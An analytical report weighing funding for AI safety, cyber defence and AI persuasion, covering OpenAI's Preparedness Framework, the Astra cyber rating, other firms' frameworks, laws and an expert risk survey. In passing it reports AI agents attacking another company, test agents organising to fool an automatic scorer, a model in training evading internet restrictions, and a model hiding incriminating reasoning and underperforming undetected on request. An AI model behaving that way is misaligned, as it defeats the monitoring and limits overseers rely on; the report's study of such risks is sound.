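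### A dollar for cyber defence or a dollar for survival

The world spends about $250 billion a year on cybersecurity and about $2 billion on AI safety. Suppose cyberattacks do $1 trillion of direct damage a year, a deliberately high figure, and doubling security spending would halve it. The extra $250 billion would then prevent $500 billion of damage, or $2 for each dollar spent. A modest return is likely when spending is already this high, because companies keep buying protection until the next dollar barely pays for itself.

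For AI, the 0.1% chance of extinction used earlier means 8.2 million expected deaths among people now alive. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $82 trillion. The least certain input is how much of this loss a second $2 billion would prevent.

| Share of the extinction risk that doubling one year's spending removes | Expected lives saved | Good done per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,000 | $410 |
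| 0.1% | 8,200 | $41 |
| 0.01% | 820 | $4.10 |
| 0.001% | 82 | $0.41 |

AI safety ranks above cyber defence if doubling the money removes more than about 0.005% of the risk. Even the lowest score on 80,000 Hours' tractability scale corresponds to 0.01%, but that figure is a convention, not evidence, and no one has yet measured a fall in extinction risk from AI safety work. Someone who believes that people working on AI safety have no idea what they are doing can rationally choose the last row and fund cyber defence.

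The comparison also treats cybersecurity as one problem and counts only direct damage. Most of the $250 billion protects banks, shops and offices. Hardly any of it pays for preventing the theft of a frontier model's weights or catching AI agents that break out of a test, the parts of cybersecurity most likely to affect humanity's survival. A funder should judge such projects alongside alignment, as Coefficient Giving does by including security in its AI safety work.

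By the same method, an extra dollar could do as much good spent on persuasion risk as on AI safety. On Shah's figures, alignment failure is 100 times as likely as persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe. But if AI safety gets $2 billion and work on persuasion gets $20 million, an extra dollar is proportionally a 100 times larger increase for persuasion. The two factors cancel if doubling the money removes the same share of each risk. That assumption is doubtful because researchers have become good at measuring persuasion but have no tested way of preventing a permanent loss of good judgement. Shah's main doubt about such work was whether it would target the right problem.

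### Leaving cyber defence to the victims

People often give cyberattacks low priority because they expect others to deal with them. A company that loses money to hackers has a reason to buy protection, and the failures are usually visible, so everybody can learn from them. The $250 billion is good evidence that this works, at least for organisations that can afford protection.

The 2026 programmes that give defenders early access to strong models are further evidence. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to let large technology companies and open-source groups search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. It offered up to $100 million of free use. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Both companies had commercial reasons to do this, since a wave of attacks with their models would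 drive away customers and invite regulation. A charity didn't need to pay for this access and could hardly have afforded as much.

Giving defenders early access to an AI model does little for a small water company that can't install last year's security patches, and the head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model.

Potential victims also buy too little protection when much of the harm would fall on others. A blood-testing firm might face a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost the firm $5 million and its patients and hospitals $45 million. Removing that risk would be worth $500,000 a year to the firm and $5 million to society. If removing it cost $1 million a year, the firm would refuse. Regulation or a subsidy can fix this, so work on either may do much more good than another security product.

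Some attacks are also easier to notice than others. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, but spies try to stay hidden, and a company might not discover for months that a rival had copied its newest AI model. The market is therefore good at preventing the attacks that do most of the everyday damage, but worse at preventing those most likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe, partly because no company can insure itself against human extinction.

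### Victims who don't notice

The case for leaving the problem to others is much weaker for persuasion. A bank customer who loses his savings to a scam will complain, and his bank may have to refund him. A voter whom a chatbot has misled about a candidate has lost no money and usually thinks he has learned something, so he sees no reason to complain or to pay for protection.

The companies best placed to help may profit from telling users what they want to hear. Meta and other social media firms have cut the staff who monitor content or closed their platforms to researchers who study misinformation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As Pro-Democracy Philanthropy Grows, Experts Warn of Many Obstacles to Combating Misinformation*. Governments can be unreliable too, because the party in power may benefit from the propaganda or regard the research as an attack on its supporters.

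Some people have a reason to look for harmful persuasion by AI. Politicians notice false claims about themselves, newspapers like exposing rivals' mistakes, and AI companies don't want a reputation for brainwashing. But all of them are more likely to catch a crude fake video than a slight bias in millions of private conversations. A programme for persuasion modelled on Glasswing would give independent researchers new models before release, along with records of conversations from users who agree to share them. AISI's experiments cover part of what early access would allow, but few outsiders can study how real users' beliefs change over months.

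### Masks and the Year 2000

Dai's example of mask stockpiling before Covid casts doubt on the idea that somebody will deal with a visible problem. Nearly every government failed to stockpile masks, even though experts had warned of a pandemic for decades and voters would be among the victims. Reusable masks for every American would have cost roughly $10 billion, at about $30 each. Congress later approved more than $4 trillion in pandemic relief.

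Governments did better at paying for Covid-19 vaccines, which were ready within a year of the virus's discovery. Before 2000, governments and companies also spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and little went wrong. But the Year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline and an agreed solution, and the vaccine effort began once people were dying. Institutions seem to be much worse at spending money on a danger with no known date, even when the amount is trivial.

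That pattern is fairly reassuring about ordinary cybercrime, which happens every day, but worrying about catastrophic attacks, persuasion and loss of control, none of which has a predictable date. Dai's example therefore supports early work on all three, but doesn't show that persuasion should come first.

### What can wait for better AI

Some problems may become much easier once AI systems can do most research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. People could leave many of the resulting problems to later AI systems, but the paper argues that this won't work for all of them. Some decisions will come before those systems can help, and some will be hard to reverse. For instance, rules about who may control the most powerful systems are easier to agree on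 while nobody knows who will have them.

Alignment is the clearest case of work that can't all be left to later AI systems, because people would have to trust those systems to do it. A misaligned system might sabotage the research or produce a solution that only looks right. Researchers need a way to check the work of the first systems that can help, though they don't need to solve the whole problem before using them.

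Much of cyber defence can wait, because a better model will find next year's security flaws with less work than people would need now, and the damage from most attacks can be repaired. But replacing a hospital's old equipment or stocking spare transformers takes years, so that work has to start early.

Persuasion is in between. AI will improve the tools that detect one-sided arguments, and researchers will know more about what they have to defend against. As an invented example, suppose persuasion work has a 5% chance of targeting the right problem today and a 25% chance in three years. If there is a 20% chance that the damage becomes permanent before then, waiting raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%. If the figures for alignment are 50% today and 60% in three years, with a 40% chance that it will be too late by then, waiting lowers the chance from 50% to 36%. A funder could therefore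 take persuasion seriously and still save most of her persuasion funding for later.

Some work on persuasion loses its value if it is delayed. Nobody can go back and measure what people believed before they started relying on AI assistants, so long-term studies need to begin soon. A rule that chatbots must disclose who pays for their political opinions will also be easier to pass before political parties depend on opinions whose funding is undisclosed.

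### Public reasoning as a shared input

If AI persuasion weakens society's judgement, as Kokotajlo argues it could, work on every other risk will become less effective. 80,000 Hours recommends counting such spillovers as part of a problem's importance, though they are hard to estimate.

AI persuasion's indirect effects on other risks could be large compared with current spending. If worse public debate made $2 billion a year of AI safety work 1% less effective, the annual loss would be $20 million, as much as the assumed budget for work on AI persuasion. Worse debate would also hamper work on pandemics and nuclear war, and could prevent people from noticing that they had ranked the risks wrongly.

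But the spillover argument favours anything that helps people think clearly, and local newspapers, science teaching and honest statistics might do more than research on chatbots. Much AI safety work also depends on a few thousand officials, engineers and executives rather than the whole public. The argument is more convincing for a project that protects those people's judgement, such as testing whether civil servants' AI assistants give biased advice about AI regulation.

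### Why the top risk shouldn't get everything

80,000 Hours thinks the returns on extra resources usually fall roughly logarithmically, so each doubling does about the same amount of good. Raising a field's budget from $1 million to $2 million does about as much good as raising it from $2 million to $4 million. If returns never fell, all the money should go to whichever risk offered the most good per dollar.

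Under this rule, the best split gives each field a share of effort proportional to the good that doubling the work there would do. The table shows this split for the laboratory with forty staff, assuming nobody else works on either problem.

| Good done by doubling alignment work, compared with doubling persuasion work | Staff on alignment | Staff on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 39.6 | 0.4 |
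| 13.5 times as much | 37 | 3 |
| 3 times as much | 30 | 10 |

A real laboratory also has to consider what others already fund. If the ratio is 13.5, persuasion should get about $140 million of the roughly $2 billion spent on the two fields, seven times the $20 million it is assumed to get now. A small funder should then put all her new money into persuasion, even though she considers alignment far more important. If the ratio is 100, the current split is about right.

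Nobody could spend the missing $120 million well in one year, because persuasion research doesn't have enough trained people or good proposals. AI safety has a milder version of the same problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that donors hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. It is a job advertisement for Coefficient Giving, which has a reason to stress the shortage. Some good projects still seem to go without money, though. In one $1 million Manifund round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 projects got grants.

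The shortage of money may end soon. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. If donations grow faster than the supply of competent researchers, each extra dollar for alignment will achieve less, and work on persuasion and the neglected parts of cybersecurity will look better by comparison.

Effort should also be spread because people are good at different things. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as a typical worker, so personal fit can matter more than a ratio of 13.5. A psychologist who runs excellent long-term studies of belief might be twenty times as productive on persuasion as on alignment, and should probably keep working on persuasion. An engineer who can secure a data centre should be slow to retrain as a mediocre alignment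 theorist, especially if the data centre holds a model at risk of theft.

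## How AI companies and laws rank the risks

AI companies and lawmakers mostly rank risks by drawing a line. Companies have to test their models for risks above the line and build safeguards against them, but these duties don't apply to risks below it. Risks above the line usually aren't ranked any further, so an ability that might help to kill 5,000 people can carry the same duties as one that might help to kill everyone.

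OpenAI's rules are the most useful to examine in detail because the company has published its criteria, dropped persuasion on the basis of them, and given one of its models the highest rating for cyber.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide which abilities could make its models dangerous and what to do about them. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a "tracked category" if it creates a risk that passes five tests. OpenAI has not published a verdict for each test, so the last two columns of the table give verdicts inferred from the evidence on each risk.

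| Test | What it requires | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable chain of causes from the ability to severe harm | Passes | Passes |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Passes | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that does severe harm | Passes on imagined attacks, not past ones | Passes in some scenarios |
| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Passes | Doubtful |
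| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Passes because the harm is sudden | Usually fails |

Three kinds of ability are in the tracked categories: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

Cyber risk passes OpenAI's severity test only because the test requires a plausible scenario, not a precedent. The 24 major cyber events in Johansmeyer's catalogue cost about $356 billion in total, so 27 years of attacks and accidents would add up to roughly one severe harm. The financial threshold is also higher than the one for deaths, since even $200 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths at $10 million a life. This makes it harder for cyberattacks to qualify, because they have caused large financial losses but few deaths.

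Cyber harms can pass the last test more easily because it requires a harm to be either immediate or irreparable, not both. A blackout that engineers repair within a month passes because people feel it immediately, while a harm that builds up over ten years passes only if nobody can repair it.

OpenAI also tracks cyber capability because a model that could hack past its monitoring and isolation could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. By this argument, cyber capability is an existential risk factor, and the Hugging Face attack has since made the argument much stronger.

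*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, disputes cyber's place in the framework. It calls cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that people can use only through the company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and OpenAI could then withdraw the model. This is a good point about criminals who pay for access, but it doesn't apply to a thief who has copied the model's weights. It also assumes that the company will notice the misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked another company.

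### How persuasion lost its place

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published on 18 December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyber, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the top level, Critical, if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and its successor o1 "medium" for persuasion, two levels below Critical.

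Version 2 removed persuasion. OpenAI gave the reason that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. It didn't say which criteria persuasion fails.

AI-enabled persuasion could probably meet the test for severity. In the earlier vaccine example, a one-point drop in uptake led to 250 extra deaths, so a ten-point drop would lead to 2,500 in one country. That would be severe harm, although no experiment suggests that AI could cause so large a drop. It is less clear whether persuasion meets the test for new harms. AI models now out-argue expert humans in conversation, but propaganda is old, and the Yale cost comparison did not clearly show that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes than advertisements.

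The requirement that harm be sudden is a bigger difficulty. Most harm from persuasion is slow, and most of it is reversible, so it fails both parts of the last test unless someone can show that a particular change would be permanent.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI still promised to handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this would include monitoring how people used the models after release.

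The change still matters because the first version could have kept a model off the market if its persuasion score was high enough. Under the second, OpenAI releases the model and then looks for people who abuse it, so it can find abuse too late. Before OpenAI found the Iranian operation that invented seven journalists, some news outlets had printed its stories.

### When the victims don't want a remedy

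In his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, objected strongly to the removal. He concedes that the last test has a sensible purpose, since there is less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But he thinks persuasion could be impossible to undo because the people it persuaded would no longer want to undo it.

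Suppose an AI assistant gradually convinces most of a country's voters that nobody should regulate AI assistants. Parliament could in theory fix this quickly by passing a law, but there would be no majority for it, and the voters would regard any attempt to change their minds as manipulation. A company whose customer data has leaked, by contrast, knows that something has gone wrong and wants it to stop.

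Mowshowitz also suggests that a model with Critical persuasion abilities could convince people that it lacked them. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing participants' opinions with those of a control group, instead of asking participants whether the model is persuasive. The model might still influence researchers who read its arguments.

Persuasion never reaches everyone, which is the best reply to his main objection. The family of a man in a cult can see what has happened to him even if he can't, and opposition parties, courts and foreign newspapers can see what has happened to a country's voters. The measured effects of AI persuasion also mostly fade within a year, without anybody trying to reverse them. For the harm to become impossible to remedy, an AI system would have to persuade nearly everyone with the power to object and then keep them persuaded.

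No current model can do that, so leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories was defensible in 2025. But OpenAI should have put it in Version 2's "research categories", which cover abilities that could do severe harm but don't yet meet the five tests. These include nuclear weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, and persuasion fits the description at least as well. Making persuasion a research category would not have delayed any releases, but it would have committed OpenAI to working out how persuasion could do severe harm and how to measure it, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible.

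### Risks that nobody can measure or foresee

A rule that requires a company to stop at a certain level of danger is useless unless the danger can be measured, because otherwise nobody can tell when a model has reached that level. A vague rule also lets the company decide afterwards that the level was higher.

But whether we can measure a risk depends on our instruments, not on how bad the harm would be. Suppose one ability has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, and good tests exist for it. Another has a 1% chance of killing a million, and nobody knows how to test for it. A company that follows the rule strictly will track the smaller risk and ignore one a hundred times larger. It would do better to set thresholds for the risks it can measure and pay for research on those it can't.

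Researchers can measure persuasion precisely, as the number of points a conversation moves opinion on a 100-point scale. But nobody knows how large a shift it would take to wreck a democracy, or whether that question makes sense. OpenAI requires evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, and no persuasion experiment does this yet.

Loss of control poses a worse measurement problem, because a model may become harder to measure as it becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than the older model. Even so, if a model can fail a test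 on purpose, its failure is weak evidence that it is safe.

The plausibility test also misses dangers for which nobody has yet described a chain of causes. OpenAI's first version allowed for "unknown unknowns", and Mowshowitz also criticised their removal. The Hugging Face attack supports his criticism, because few people before July 2026 would have listed a thousand test agents organising themselves to fool an automatic scorer as a plausible cause of a break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

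### What the highest rating set off

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. A model rated High makes existing ways of doing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up an unprecedented way of doing severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and must halt development until it has specified them.

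A model counts as Critical for cyber if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the then-unreleased Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first OpenAI model to receive it.

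Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did well again, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

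OpenAI slowed down during the same weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

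The rating doesn't fully explain the slowdown. OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face attack as well as to the early evidence about Astra, and the two-week pause came directly after the attack. The company might have paused even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking.

The rating also did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical, though OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested Astra with requests meant to trick it into helping with attacks, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Other defences, such as automatic filters and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts, have to stop the attempts that Astra does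 not refuse.

The restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts they will prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses. A small water company that isn't one of the chosen testers gets a less useful model because cyber risk ranks high. Persuasion has no threshold that could trigger similar restrictions.

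Any ranking that relies on a threshold can treat similar risks very differently. A risk just above the threshold may delay a company's most important product, while one just below it gets a paragraph in the terms of service. Nobody can estimate either risk accurately enough to justify such different treatment.

### How firm the rules are

It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule about halting development. It kept training on a smaller scale after 7 August, and restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. In its defence, the rating was not yet official, and *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient for such a model. But version 2 had left the Critical standard to be written later, so OpenAI set the standard at the same time as it decided that Astra met it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations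 on these questions. OpenAI's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is the same as for overdetermined catastrophes. If criminals can already attack hospitals with another company's model, keeping OpenAI's model from them will protect few hospitals. However, each company can make this argument about the others, and if they all expect a rival to go first, they may all prepare to release models that none would have released alone.

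When OpenAI wrote version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It doesn't seem to have done so. In August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework, a change Constantin describes as a rewrite. On 29 September it published guidelines for training models safely and said it was still working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. On 18 November it published a longer statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from research to public release. It doesn't appear to have published version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by the end of that month.

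Failures of control have interrupted OpenAI's work more than its cyber threshold has. On 20 September, a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Version 2 has no tracked category called loss of control. It tracks self-improvement, but puts a model's ability to copy itself, work alone for long periods or undermine safeguards in its research categories. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that it now ranks loss of control higher than it does in its written rules.

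### Other companies draw the line elsewhere

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind calls its approach exploratory. Both companies had access to much the same published research, so their different decisions come from their criteria and judgement.

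Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy differs most on cyber. Version 3, from February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, and for automated research, but no formal one for cyberattacks. Two months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. A company can therefore give a risk high priority without setting a formal threshold for it, but outsiders then have no rule to hold the company to.

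Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers only cyber risks and risks from chemical and biological weapons. One of its cyber scenarios is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, so it includes a kind of harmful persuasion but classes it as a cyber risk. Mowshowitz traces OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test to Meta, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria.

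### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that follow it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code sets no minimum death toll for a risk. Each company proposes its own risk levels and explains which are acceptable.

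California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

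New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments brought the law close to California's.

These laws have led OpenAI to address persuasion again. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document covers harmful manipulation alongside cyber, weapons and loss of control. It describes three tiers of cyber ability, the highest of which matches the Critical threshold almost word for word. It sets no tiers for manipulation, and the laws have not yet made OpenAI say what level would be unacceptable. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand,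 which is roughly what it thought when it dropped persuasion in 2025.

The table compares the editions described above. All of them also cover chemical and biological weapons.

| Rules | Cyber | Persuasion | Loss of control | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Tracked | Dropped | Self-improvement tracked, other abilities under research | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
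| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Three tiers | Named, no tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes, partly exploratory | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No formal threshold | No | Sabotage and automated research | Levels of ability, with no death toll |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes | Only fraud and scams | No | Ability to enable a listed catastrophic scenario |
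| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Set by each company |
| California, SB 53 | Only without meaningful human oversight | Not named | Yes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California | Not named | Close to California | Close to California |

Only the EU code and the two documents that follow or resemble it list manipulation alongside cyber risks and loss of control. All the rules set their thresholds far below human extinction. OpenAI would count a disaster that killed 5,000 people as severe, and extinction would kill more than a million times as many. The rules cover existential risks in principle, but don't give them priority over a serious industrial accident.

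OpenAI's threshold for deaths is roughly a hundred times higher than California's. The two may be consistent because they lead to different actions. OpenAI's threshold can lead it to halt development of a new model, whereas California mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These requirements are much less of a burden than a halt, so it makes sense to apply them to smaller dangers.

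California's condition about human oversight is harder to defend. The hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain's economy well over $1 billion. If a gang did the same to an American carmaker and directed an AI model at every step, the attack would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, but it might if the model finished the attack unsupervised. The victims would lose the same amount either way. The condition does focus the law on the danger that is specific to AI, and gangs that direct their own attacks are already breaking other laws.

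The words "single incident" are a bigger obstacle for persuasion. The 250 deaths in the vaccine example are five times California's threshold, but they would result from millions of separate conversations, and no investigator could trace them to one incident. Lawmakers can't just delete the words, because many ordinary products contribute to more than 50 deaths over several years. A different duty would suit persuasion better. For example, the law could require the largest AI companies to pay for independent yearly measurements of how far their assistants shift users' opinions on disputed questions, and to publish the results.

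## How experts and the public rank the risks

A handful of companies and legislatures set the thresholds for AI risk, but surveys collect opinions from many more people. In some surveys, respondents seem to rank cyberattacks and false information above loss of control. However, most of these surveys measured how much harm people expect from AI in the next few years, or how worried they are, rather than what they think most threatens humanity's survival.

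### 272 experts and 24 risks

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri and his colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

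Experts rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gave 30 points to "substantial" (3), 50 to "severe" (4) and 20 to "catastrophic", the risk's average severity would be 3.9. They did this once assuming that nobody added new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts.

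The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new safeguards are introduced. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. It also shows AI pursuing its own goals, the study's closest equivalent to loss of control.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
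| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The order of the top five means very little, because only 0.05 of a point separates first from fifth. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but the 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap.

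With safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks but not for false information. This doesn't show that false information is easier to deal with, because it started only 2.8 points above that threshold, while the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks fell by more than two-fifths and were still above it. The researchers also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. They did not ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much good extra work on each risk would do.

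Adding up the chances of different risks would be a mistake, because the same disaster can fall under several of them. If a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, and criminals use it to shut down a power grid, that counts as competition, a dangerous capability and a cyberattack. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against calculating a single total. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, called competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", as Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The study ranks this risk factor alongside the harms it contributes to.

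### A million deaths and extinction in the same box

The top level of the study's scale, a 5, covers a million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, and it has no upper limit. The guidance for experts also listed "existential threat to humanity" and authoritarian lock-in at this level. An expert who was certain that AI would kill a million people would therefore have given the same score as one who was certain that it would kill everyone.

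Averaging severity loses even more information. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, which means at most 99 deaths. Another has an even chance of doing negligible harm or causing a catastrophe. Both score 3, but the second has at least 500,000 expected deaths. This helps explain how false information could score higher than AI pursuing its own goals, even though the experts thought false information was less likely to end in catastrophe.

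Taking permanence into account could easily reverse the ranking. Suppose every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks killed a million people. At a 21% probability, the expected toll would be 210,000. If one in a hundred of the catastrophes from AI pursuing its own goals ended in extinction, the expected toll from those extinctions would be about 14 million, more than 60 times as many. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, because nobody asked the experts what share of these catastrophes would end in extinction.

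A different problem is that the financial threshold is far lower than the threshold for deaths. At the $10 million a life used earlier, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. At least one expert apparently spread the $100 billion over the five years, because the written comments include a claim that AI-related scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. In another comment, an expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing.

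If ordinary fraud were enough to count as a catastrophe, the panel's estimate of the chance of one would be close to 100%, not 21%. Most of the panel must have had something worse in mind, but the averages don't show what. The researchers admit that their examples of catastrophic harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

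### Risks that share a category, and risks that don't

The study groups cyberattacks with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a single category, "Weapons and cyberattacks". An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any plausible cyberattack, so an expert might give the category a high chance of catastrophe while thinking that cyberattacks add almost nothing to that chance. Slattery attributes the high ranking partly to AI's rapid progress in coding and to the amount of infrastructure that depends on software, so cyberattacks probably account for some of the 21%, but the study doesn't measure how much.

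MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides persuasion among several risks. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a drug dose invented by a chatbot. A government's propaganda campaign belongs under "disinformation, surveillance and influence", a romance scam under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", and the breakdown of a shared sense of reality under a fourth heading. A model's ability to persuade is also listed among the dangerous capabilities. A high severity rating for false information is therefore weak evidence about the harm from AI persuasion.

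The division may affect the ranking. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose loss of a shared reality. If no expert chose both of the last two, a combined category would have come first with 43.7%. If everyone who chose loss of a shared reality also chose disinformation and influence, the combined figure would be 22.1%, and weapons and cyberattacks would still come first.

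### Who was on the panel

Experts with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications could take part. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and an open self-nomination form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't. About 79% of respondents worked in Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

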